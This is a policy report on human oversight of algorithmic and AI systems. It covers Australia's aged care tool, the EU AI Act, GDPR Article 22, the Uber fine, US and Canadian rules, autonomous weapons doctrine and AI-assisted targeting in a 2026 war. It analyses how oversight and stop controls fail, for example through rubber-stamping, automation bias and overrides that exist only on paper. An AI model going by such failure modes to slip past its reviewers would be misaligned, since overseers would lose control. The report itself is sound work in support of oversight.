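# Human oversight of autonomous algorithmic systems: what it takes to make it work

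## What human oversight is and what it needs

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an algorithmic system. An algorithmic system is software that makes, recommends or carries out decisions, together with its data and the organisation that runs it. Lawmakers and companies rely on oversight as a safeguard in fields such as welfare, medicine, policing and hiring, where a wrong output can deprive someone of money, health or liberty. They expect a person close to the software to notice when it goes wrong and correct the error.

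In Australia's system of home care for older people, a person formally decides each applicant's level of ongoing support but cannot change the level an algorithm has set. Someone who wants publicly funded help at home first meets an assessor, who enters the answers to a long set of questions into a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm turns the answers into a classification level, which determines the funding. An assessment delegate, who holds delegated legal power, then formally decides the level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act. But in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of emails and briefing notes released under freedom of information law, officials write that the rules under the Act do "not allow for an ongoing classification different to the IAT Outcome". The program still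 has an override function, which prompts staff for a reason, but since 1 November 2025 they may use it only to recommend certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. They may not use it to move a person from home support level 3 to level 4, and the department monitors overrides to enforce this.

At a Senate inquiry in 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of the human assessors was. The inquiry heard that they are there to run the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

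The department argues that funding is limited and that, if people with similar needs should get similar support, every override is a chance for unequal treatment. It also points out that it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. But the consultants Taylor Fry, who reviewed those data for the department, mainly assessed whether the data could support a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. They expressly excluded the question of whether such a system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

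On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The investigation established that the law names delegates as the decision-makers but does not let them replace the algorithm's result with their own decision. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let them do so where a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were correct, so it is not known how often delegates with the power to override them would have made better decisions.

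### The systems and the people around them

Oversight problems arise with scoring formulas as well as with neural networks. The Australian aged care tool, for example, runs on a "rules-based algorithm", according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

Autonomy is how far a system goes before a person has to act. It depends as much on the rules around the software as on the software itself. In Australia, a new edition of a staff manual raised a system's autonomy. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal someone has set, using tools such as files, browsers or payments, so it has a good deal of autonomy by design. For example, if a manager gives an agent a destination and a budget and asks it to arrange a business trip, the agent picks the websites, compares the fares and fills in the forms. Unless someone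 has arranged otherwise, the manager first learns of its choices when the tickets arrive.

The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. An employer that screens applicants with purchased software is a deployer, and a public body that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer. The reviewer checks the system's outputs or actions, and an override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the system proposed. The reviewer depends on both the provider and the deployer. The provider decides what appears on the screen and whether there is a stop button, while the deployer chooses the reviewer, sets the workload and defines the limits of the reviewer's authority.

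### Approving, monitoring, and deciding on use

In one form of oversight, often called having a "human in the loop", a reviewer must approve each action before it takes effect. An agent that must ask before every payment works this way, and officially the Australian delegate does too. In another, the "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene, like the supervisor of a fleet of driverless cars. If that supervisor is absent, the cars keep driving, whereas payments that need approval wait until the reviewer returns.

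People can also check an output later, after the person it affects has contested it, and they can check every output or only samples. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg made these points at a 2025 research seminar, and *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises her talk. In this report, case review means a person checking individual outputs or actions, before or after they take effect.

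Other people, usually more senior than the reviewers, decide whether and how the system is used. They choose the cases it handles, set its thresholds, decide what reviewers may do, and can withdraw it. In Australia, a decision in the 2024–25 Budget process removed the override, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. No delegate could have restored it. When case review fails, the cause is often a decision made by these more senior people rather than by the reviewer.

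Opinions differ on where oversight does the most good. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, concentrates on oversight while the system is running, because a person can then still stop an output before it does harm. That is surely right for a single bad decision. But when a fault recurs in thousands of cases, someone who can change the system or switch it off achieves far more in an hour than a reviewer who checks cases one at a time.

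### What people want from oversight

The most common reason for oversight is to catch errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main objective of oversight, and notes the related hope that people judge unusual cases better than software does. Another reason is to protect rights and dignity. A person whose care or liberty is at stake may have a claim to be considered by someone who can take in circumstances the form doesn't cover. When the Ombudsman opened the aged care investigation, Australia's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). Oversight can also keep a person answerable for explaining and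 justifying the decision.

Oversight can serve one of these purposes while failing another, more easily than policy documents tend to suggest. Sterz and colleagues describe a method for sharing decisions between software and people. The software returns a set of possible answers, and its designers fix in advance a minimum probability that the set contains the right one. If the set has only one answer, that answer is accepted without human review. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people who choose from such a set are more accurate than people who choose freely, so the method can help prevent errors. But no person considers an applicant's case when the software returns a single answer, and if the applicant was owed a hearing, better accuracy doesn't make up for the lack of one. Conversely, an official may listen patiently to everyone but override a string of correct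 outputs, so that people are treated better but receive less accurate decisions.

The Australian arrangement does reasonably well on formal answerability, since the older person receives notice of a decision under a named section of an Act and has 28 days to ask for a review. But the delegate's signature does nothing to catch a wrong level when the decision is made. Aged Care Guide, an Australian information site, reports that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while another 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 were found to have no legal standing. These figures suggest that delegates approve decisions that a later reader finds reason to change. They can't be read as an error rate for the whole system, because the people who ask for a review are the ones with most reason to think something went wrong.

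### Four conditions for a reviewer who can reduce risk

Sterz and colleagues hold that human oversight is effective, meaning that the reviewer's presence reliably lowers a risk, if and only if the reviewer meets four conditions. Some action that averts the risk must be available to the reviewer (causal power), who must also know about it (epistemic access), be capable of carrying it through (self-control) and want to do so (fitting intentions). A reviewer can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other three.

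Causal power means that the reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a worker sees a factory robot's arm swing towards a colleague and immediately hits the stop button, but the button doesn't work. The worker was alert, understood the danger and wanted to prevent it, but lacked the power to do so. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option, and they treat a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default as equivalent. Committees can also lack causal power. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with an algorithm, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The amount of power a reviewer needs depends on the job. The robot needs a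 stop button, but for a tool that scores university applications, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard a score and report the problem to the provider.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would avert it. Suppose an admissions reviewer is allowed to change any ranking, and is alert and fair, but sees only the ranked list and never the applications. This reviewer cannot tell a bad ranking from a good one. Real cases are usually less clear-cut. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. The pilots had every reason to act, but they knew too little about the system and had too little training on it. In the emergency they hesitated or struggled to override it, which the EDPS counts among the causes of two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

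Simple software does not guarantee this access either. In an October 2025 email among the papers of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, an official wrote that outside experts could scrutinise the aged care algorithm because it is "not a black box model". In the same email, the official conceded that the published rules leave out the equations in the algorithm's third layer, which adjusts for factors that complicate a person's care. A year later the Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. Both descriptions are fair, because the arithmetic may be simple but nobody can retrace it without the equations.

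Self-control means that the reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles on shifts so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The controls work, the display is complete and the supervisor means well, but isn't paying attention at the critical minute. Lack of sleep can have the same effect. The remedy lies mostly in the design of the job, not in the supervisor's character. In a later talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Langer and Sterz include self-control in a broader condition of "control and power", though the seminar's own summary keeps the four conditions separate. The finer division seems more useful for repairing faults, because it distinguishes broken controls, which need an engineer, from inattention, which calls for different shifts.

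Fitting intentions means that the reviewer wants to do what the role is for. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour. This person has ample power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Ordinary incentives can also spoil intentions. A hiring manager who is supposed to invite only the strongest candidates has a conflict of interest if they must also correct the software's unfairness towards candidates who look weaker on paper. A reviewer who must file a report after every override, and doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may let a wrong output pass.

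The four conditions are more useful for diagnosing why oversight fails than for measuring how effective it is. Sterz and colleagues define sufficient knowledge as enough to achieve the objective, which is close to circular. They say the vagueness is deliberate, because overseeing a robot cell and overseeing an admissions office require different amounts of knowledge and power, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. That is reasonable, but someone still has to find out how much is enough for a given system and reviewer. The conditions also concern reducing risk, and although Sterz and colleagues see no obvious conflict with other aims of oversight, a reviewer could meet all four without ever speaking to the person whose case they are reviewing.

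Two habits weaken oversight even when reviewers start out with everything they need. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, and it becomes more likely the more reliable the machine has been. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without examining them, which makes the decision effectively automated despite the human sign-off. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. More time and better training can help prevent rubber-stamping, but they would not help the Australian delegate, who must approve the same level even after studying a file for an hour.

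### The order of work

Anyone who sets up oversight, or judges whether an existing arrangement is real, does well to start with the law, which specifies where a person must take part and what that person must be able to do. The rules for weapons and automated trading are useful to read alongside those for decisions about individuals, because people in both fields have had to oversee systems faster than any reviewer. The next step is to find out whether a reviewer would catch a wrong output and whether anyone understands the system well enough to judge it. The answers shape the plan for the review and determine how much effort should go instead into maintenance (continuing to search for faults in the running system) and tuning (adjusting its thresholds and rules), and how much an AI agent may do without asking. It makes sense to name the people who answer for harm only once it is clear what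 each of them can see and change. The whole arrangement then has to be tested for as long as the system runs.

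## Legal standards for decisions about people

Some laws on automated decisions cover only decisions that software makes alone, so they do not apply when a person really makes the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the articles that replaced it in UK law and California's privacy rules work this way. Under other laws, the duties depend on the system's purpose, and the organisation must arrange human oversight regardless of who makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act is the main example, and US federal agencies and Canadian departments have comparable duties.

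Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act give organisations different reasons to employ a human reviewer. Under Article 22, a company benefits from saying that a person made the decision, and the regulator has to check whether that is true. The company gains nothing from saying so under the AI Act, which requires human oversight regardless.

The applicable standard depends on where the affected people are, what the decision does to them, and whether a public body or a company makes it. Often more than one law applies. A German employer that screens job applicants with purchased software is using a high-risk system under the AI Act, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It may also be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR, meaning decisions without meaningful human involvement. Even if the employer gives its recruiters training, authority and a stop button, it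 could still break Article 22 of the GDPR if the software rejects most applicants before any recruiter sees them.

### What the AI Act requires of providers

The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which are either systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, policing, border control and access to essential services, or products and safety components under the product laws listed in Annex I. High-risk systems need not use machine learning. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, adds a list of system types for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The list includes expert systems, which apply stored rules, as well as "Agentic AI".

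Article 14 mainly addresses the provider. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore can't offer human review as the remedy for poor data. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out.

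The fourth paragraph lists five things the system must enable its reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) They must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance. For recruitment software, this would include knowing which kinds of CV it reads badly.
- (b) They must be able to remain aware of automation bias.
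- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available. A reviewer who sees "70" has to know whether it is a probability, a rank or a percentage of points.
- (d) They must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) They must be able to intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. For a robot that may mean standing still. For a benefits system it more plausibly means that existing payments continue while new decisions wait.

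Item (d) is the hardest to meet for organisations that value uniformity. A staff manual like the one in Australian aged care could hardly satisfy it.

Item (b) is the oddest because it requires the provider to make awareness of automation bias possible but doesn't require the reviewer to show any resistance to it. Experiments are needed to test whether awareness changes what reviewers do. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that such a requirement is difficult to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That seems right, at least about context, since a provider can put a warning on the screen but the deployer decides how much time the reviewer has for each file.

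The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. These are the fields where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception removes much of the protection.

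### What the deployer must add

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's *Article 26* does not define any of these terms, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. "Support" presumably covers time, access to the underlying file and someone to ask, but the article gives no figure for workload.

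Article 26 also sets duties beyond the review of individual decisions. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that they are subject to it.

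Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover most of what Sterz and colleagues think a reviewer needs. Authority and the power to override give the reviewer causal power, while training and interpretable output provide knowledge. Support may help with attention. Neither article mentions the reviewer's incentives. A company that pays its reviewers by the number of files they close, or makes every override a nuisance, breaks no express term of either article, although a regulator could argue that its reviewers lack the necessary support.

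The 2026 amendments softened a related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support it, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 26(2) still requires competent reviewers for high-risk systems, so the change does not justify training them less.

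### Dates, draft guidelines and the missing standard

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to its recitals, it did so because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late.

If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs recruitment software in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged could remain exempt from Articles 14 and 26 for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to all these systems in the meantime.

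Under the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because human involvement cannot change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system. Linked systems that together serve a high-risk purpose, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, also count as one system under the guidelines. A provider therefore can't avoid the category by splitting a recruitment tool into several agents that each seem harmless. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, but the exemption depends on what the tool does, not on who approves its output.

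The technical standard on oversight is also a draft. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft as prEN 18229-3, with a public enquiry in Germany that ended on 7 October 2026. DIN says the draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. It may not give a deployer much help in working out how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day.

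In October 2025 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of AI standards by letting them skip the final formal vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Providers may therefore have to work with a first edition that has known, uncorrected faults. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act, which covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are developed, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

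The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, is a practical substitute until the oversight standard is final. AESIA intends to update it as the standards develop. Researchers have begun to work out how to test compliance with Article 14, for instance in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

### When a person takes a decision outside GDPR Article 22

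Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan or a lost job would normally qualify. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the affected person hasn't objected. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

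Human involvement before a decision can take it outside the prohibition on automated decisions, while human involvement afterwards is a safeguard for a decision that was lawfully automated. An appeals desk is a safeguard of this second kind and cannot turn an automated decision into a human one.

In guidelines revised in 2018, the European data protection authorities explained how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's result without any actual influence on it does not count as human involvement.

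The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score, a computed probability that she would repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would not owe people an explanation and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

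The judgment makes it harder to rely on merely having a person at the end of the process. Much depends on the meaning of "draws strongly", which the Court did not define. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An organisation can run a similar check by counting how often its staff depart from the system's output. A very low rate is a reason to investigate but does not prove rubber-stamping, because staff who examine every file will also rarely depart from a system that is usually right.

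Authorities and courts have since applied the rules to other scoring systems. According to PPC Land's trade-press report *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Austria's authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before its site visits.

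In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened a consultation on a draft tool to help organisations judge in practice whether human intervention is meaningful. According to PPC Land's summary of the draft, reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when warranted. The second requirement is more useful, because authority that nobody has ever exercised may be only nominal.

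### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber violated Article 22 by taking fully automated decisions about drivers and Article 13 by not sufficiently informing them about this. The events took place from 2018 to 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, represented by a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority led it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

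Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and deactivated them permanently if the low ratings persisted. Deactivated drivers lost all income from the platform. CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention".

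Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). If those reviews came only after a driver was deactivated, they would not address the main charge, because the driver would already have stopped earning.

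The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be very expensive. The decision is less useful for judging human review, because the authority found no reviewer whose involvement it had to assess. A company whose staff click "approve" on every deactivation can't tell from this decision how a regulator would treat it, so the 2018 guidelines remain the better guide.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's article on automated decisions from an individual right into a set of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that, under the proposal, an organisation could automate a decision even when a human could make it instead. White & Case noted after the AI Act amendments took effect that the proposed GDPR changes were still under negotiation.

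### The United Kingdom

The UK has already relaxed its version. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have replaced Article 22. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision, for the first time in the legislation itself, as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. Organisations may automate other significant decisions if, as Article 22C requires, they inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

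The British regulator sets out the most detailed criteria in its draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which it updated on 31 March 2026. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
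- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO also warns that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result, so an organisation that relies on it heavily must do more to show that its human review is meaningful.

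Two of the ICO's examples show the difference between meaningful human involvement and a solely automated decision. Human involvement is meaningful when a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. If an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, and nobody reviews or adjusts the result, the decision is solely automated. The Australian aged care decision would also be solely automated, because the delegate cannot alter the level.

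The ban on counting spot checks looks severe for an organisation that takes a hundred thousand decisions a month and cannot afford a real review of each one. If the decisions involve no sensitive data, British law usually lets it admit that they are automated and spend the money on the Article 22C safeguards instead. That seems better than paying people to approve a file every few seconds. In the EU, only organisations that fit one of Article 22's three exceptions have this choice.

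### California, the US government and Canada

California's privacy regulator completed rules in September 2025 that include requirements for automated decision-making technology. Businesses that already use this technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with those requirements. The requirements apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Technology substantially replaces a person if the business uses its output without "human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

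This is close to the British test, though shorter, and it relies on the same incentive, since a business that meets the definition does not have to notify consumers, let them opt out or explain the decision. Earlier drafts also covered technology that merely facilitated a human decision, but the regulator dropped that category after businesses objected. A business that is still covered by the rules can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting consumers appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

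US federal agencies follow White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and offer affected individuals a way to appeal where appropriate. They must also ensure human oversight and accountability suitable for the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. The memorandum gave agencies a year to apply these practices to a system or stop using it, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. Each agency decides what oversight is suitable, so an outsider has to read the agency's own documents to learn what a human reviewer can do.

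Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires more human involvement when a decision could do more harm. It applies to software that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or related assessments. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. At level I the effects are typically brief and reversible, and at level IV they are irreversible and perpetual. Software may make decisions without human involvement at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points, and a person must make the final decision.

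The grading concentrates reviewers on the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. Its weakness is that a human's final decision is only a formality until someone checks what that person knows and is free to do.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Reviewer's powers | Competence | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk use or product, whether or not a person decides | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system | Competence, training, authority and support | Provider's technical documentation; deployer's logs for at least six months |
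| GDPR Article 22 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Authority to change the decision | Competence to change it, using all relevant data | Organisation must be able to show compliance |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's draft guidance | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Discretion to alter the decision before it takes effect | Understanding of logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Record of how the reviewer took part |
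| California | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Authority to make or change the decision | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | Risk assessment, if the technology falls under the rules |
| US federal agencies | AI output as a principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety | Intervention suitable to the use | Training for operators | Testing before deployment, impact assessment and monitoring |
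| Canadian federal departments | Software that makes or supports an administrative decision | At levels III and IV, the final decision | Training that grows with the level | Published impact assessment; peer review at higher levels |

Most of these requirements concern the reviewer's authority and training. None of the six regimes sets a minimum catch rate, the share of wrong outputs put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. An organisation could meet every requirement in the table on paper and still not know whether its reviewers stop 90% of errors or 10%. Liability law largely determines who pays when a reviewer misses an error.

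### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some required that the human contribution be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can judge the quality of an algorithm's output and tell when to override it. On his reading of the research, people are mostly poor at both, and neither explanations nor training have reliably fixed this.

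Green's second criticism is that the policies do harm by reassuring people. An agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision, and legislators and courts then accept a tool they might otherwise have refused. When something goes wrong, blame shifts from the managers who bought the tool and the company that built it towards the front-line official.

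He proposes to replace this with institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision, and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. Without good evidence, it could not cite human reviewers as a safeguard. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they approved.

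The best reply is that oversight has purposes other than catching errors. If a benefits form leaves out a disabled child, an approval procedure held two years earlier does not help the parent. The Uber drivers similarly complained that software cut off their income before anyone had looked at their case. Removing the human requirement from Article 22 would have left them with less protection, whatever the average skill of reviewers. The newer laws also rely less on oversight alone than many of the policies Green collected, since the AI Act adds it to separate requirements on data, accuracy and risk management.

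This reply answers the claim that oversight rules are worthless wherever reviewers perform badly. It does not defeat Green's more limited proposal, which does not ask governments to abolish case review. Green also has the better argument about errors. If a law permits a risky system because a person will catch its mistakes, the organisation should have to show that the person does catch them.

Canada comes closest to his scheme. Departments must complete and publish an impact assessment before using a system, and outside experts must review it at the higher impact levels. The department's senior officials, or the Treasury Board for level IV, then approve the system without a public vote.

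## Legal standards for weapons and automated trading

The laws on decisions about individuals assume that a reviewer has time to examine the case. But in an air campaign or on a stock exchange, software can propose or carry out actions faster than anyone can examine them. The main standards for autonomous weapons describe the judgement or control that people must exercise, while the rules for automated trading mostly set limits that firms must build into their systems.

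### Control or judgement over weapons

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013, in a paper that criticised British policy on autonomous weapons. The group wanted people to have such control over each attack. It argued that a machine that uses force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that control would require predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability. Philosophers have since developed the phrase into a theory of responsibility.

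The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department avoids the word "control". In 2018, the US government told other states that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgment does not require manual control.

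The two phrases set different requirements for fast weapons. An officer who switches on a ship's missile defence has judged the threat, the place and the time, but the system then picks which incoming missiles to shoot at. On a strict reading of Article 36's demand, the officer would also have to understand each engagement, which nobody can do at that speed. The American phrase fits such defences better, but "appropriate" sets no minimum, so a military that wants to approve targets faster can always argue that less judgement has become appropriate.

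The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Software that only recommends targets to officers does not fit that definition, however quickly the officers approve the targets.

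Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Drafts there have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two vocabularies without settling the dispute. Austria, many Latin American states and the International Committee of the Red Cross want a binding treaty. The Committee would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The United States, Russia, India and Israel have resisted a treaty, arguing mainly that existing law is enough. China has supported a ban, but defines the weapons so narrowly that it would cover few of them. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The UN Secretary-General had set a 2026 target for a treaty, and the expert group was due to report to the Convention's review conference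 in November of that year.

Existing law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether an analyst or a program proposed it.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled command and intelligence platform, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

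One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while fifty officers on duty around the clock would have 72 minutes. Militaries also keep lists of possible targets in peacetime, so some of the checking may have happened long before the war. The number of targets approved in a day therefore doesn't establish how carefully they were checked. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the windows for review are "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He also said that Maven does so much of the work of combining intelligence that a design flaw can have outsized effects.

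Time alone would still not have been enough, because if the file is wrong, an officer who consults nothing else will reach the same answer after an hour as after a minute.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 deaths, and the local prosecutor later reported 156.

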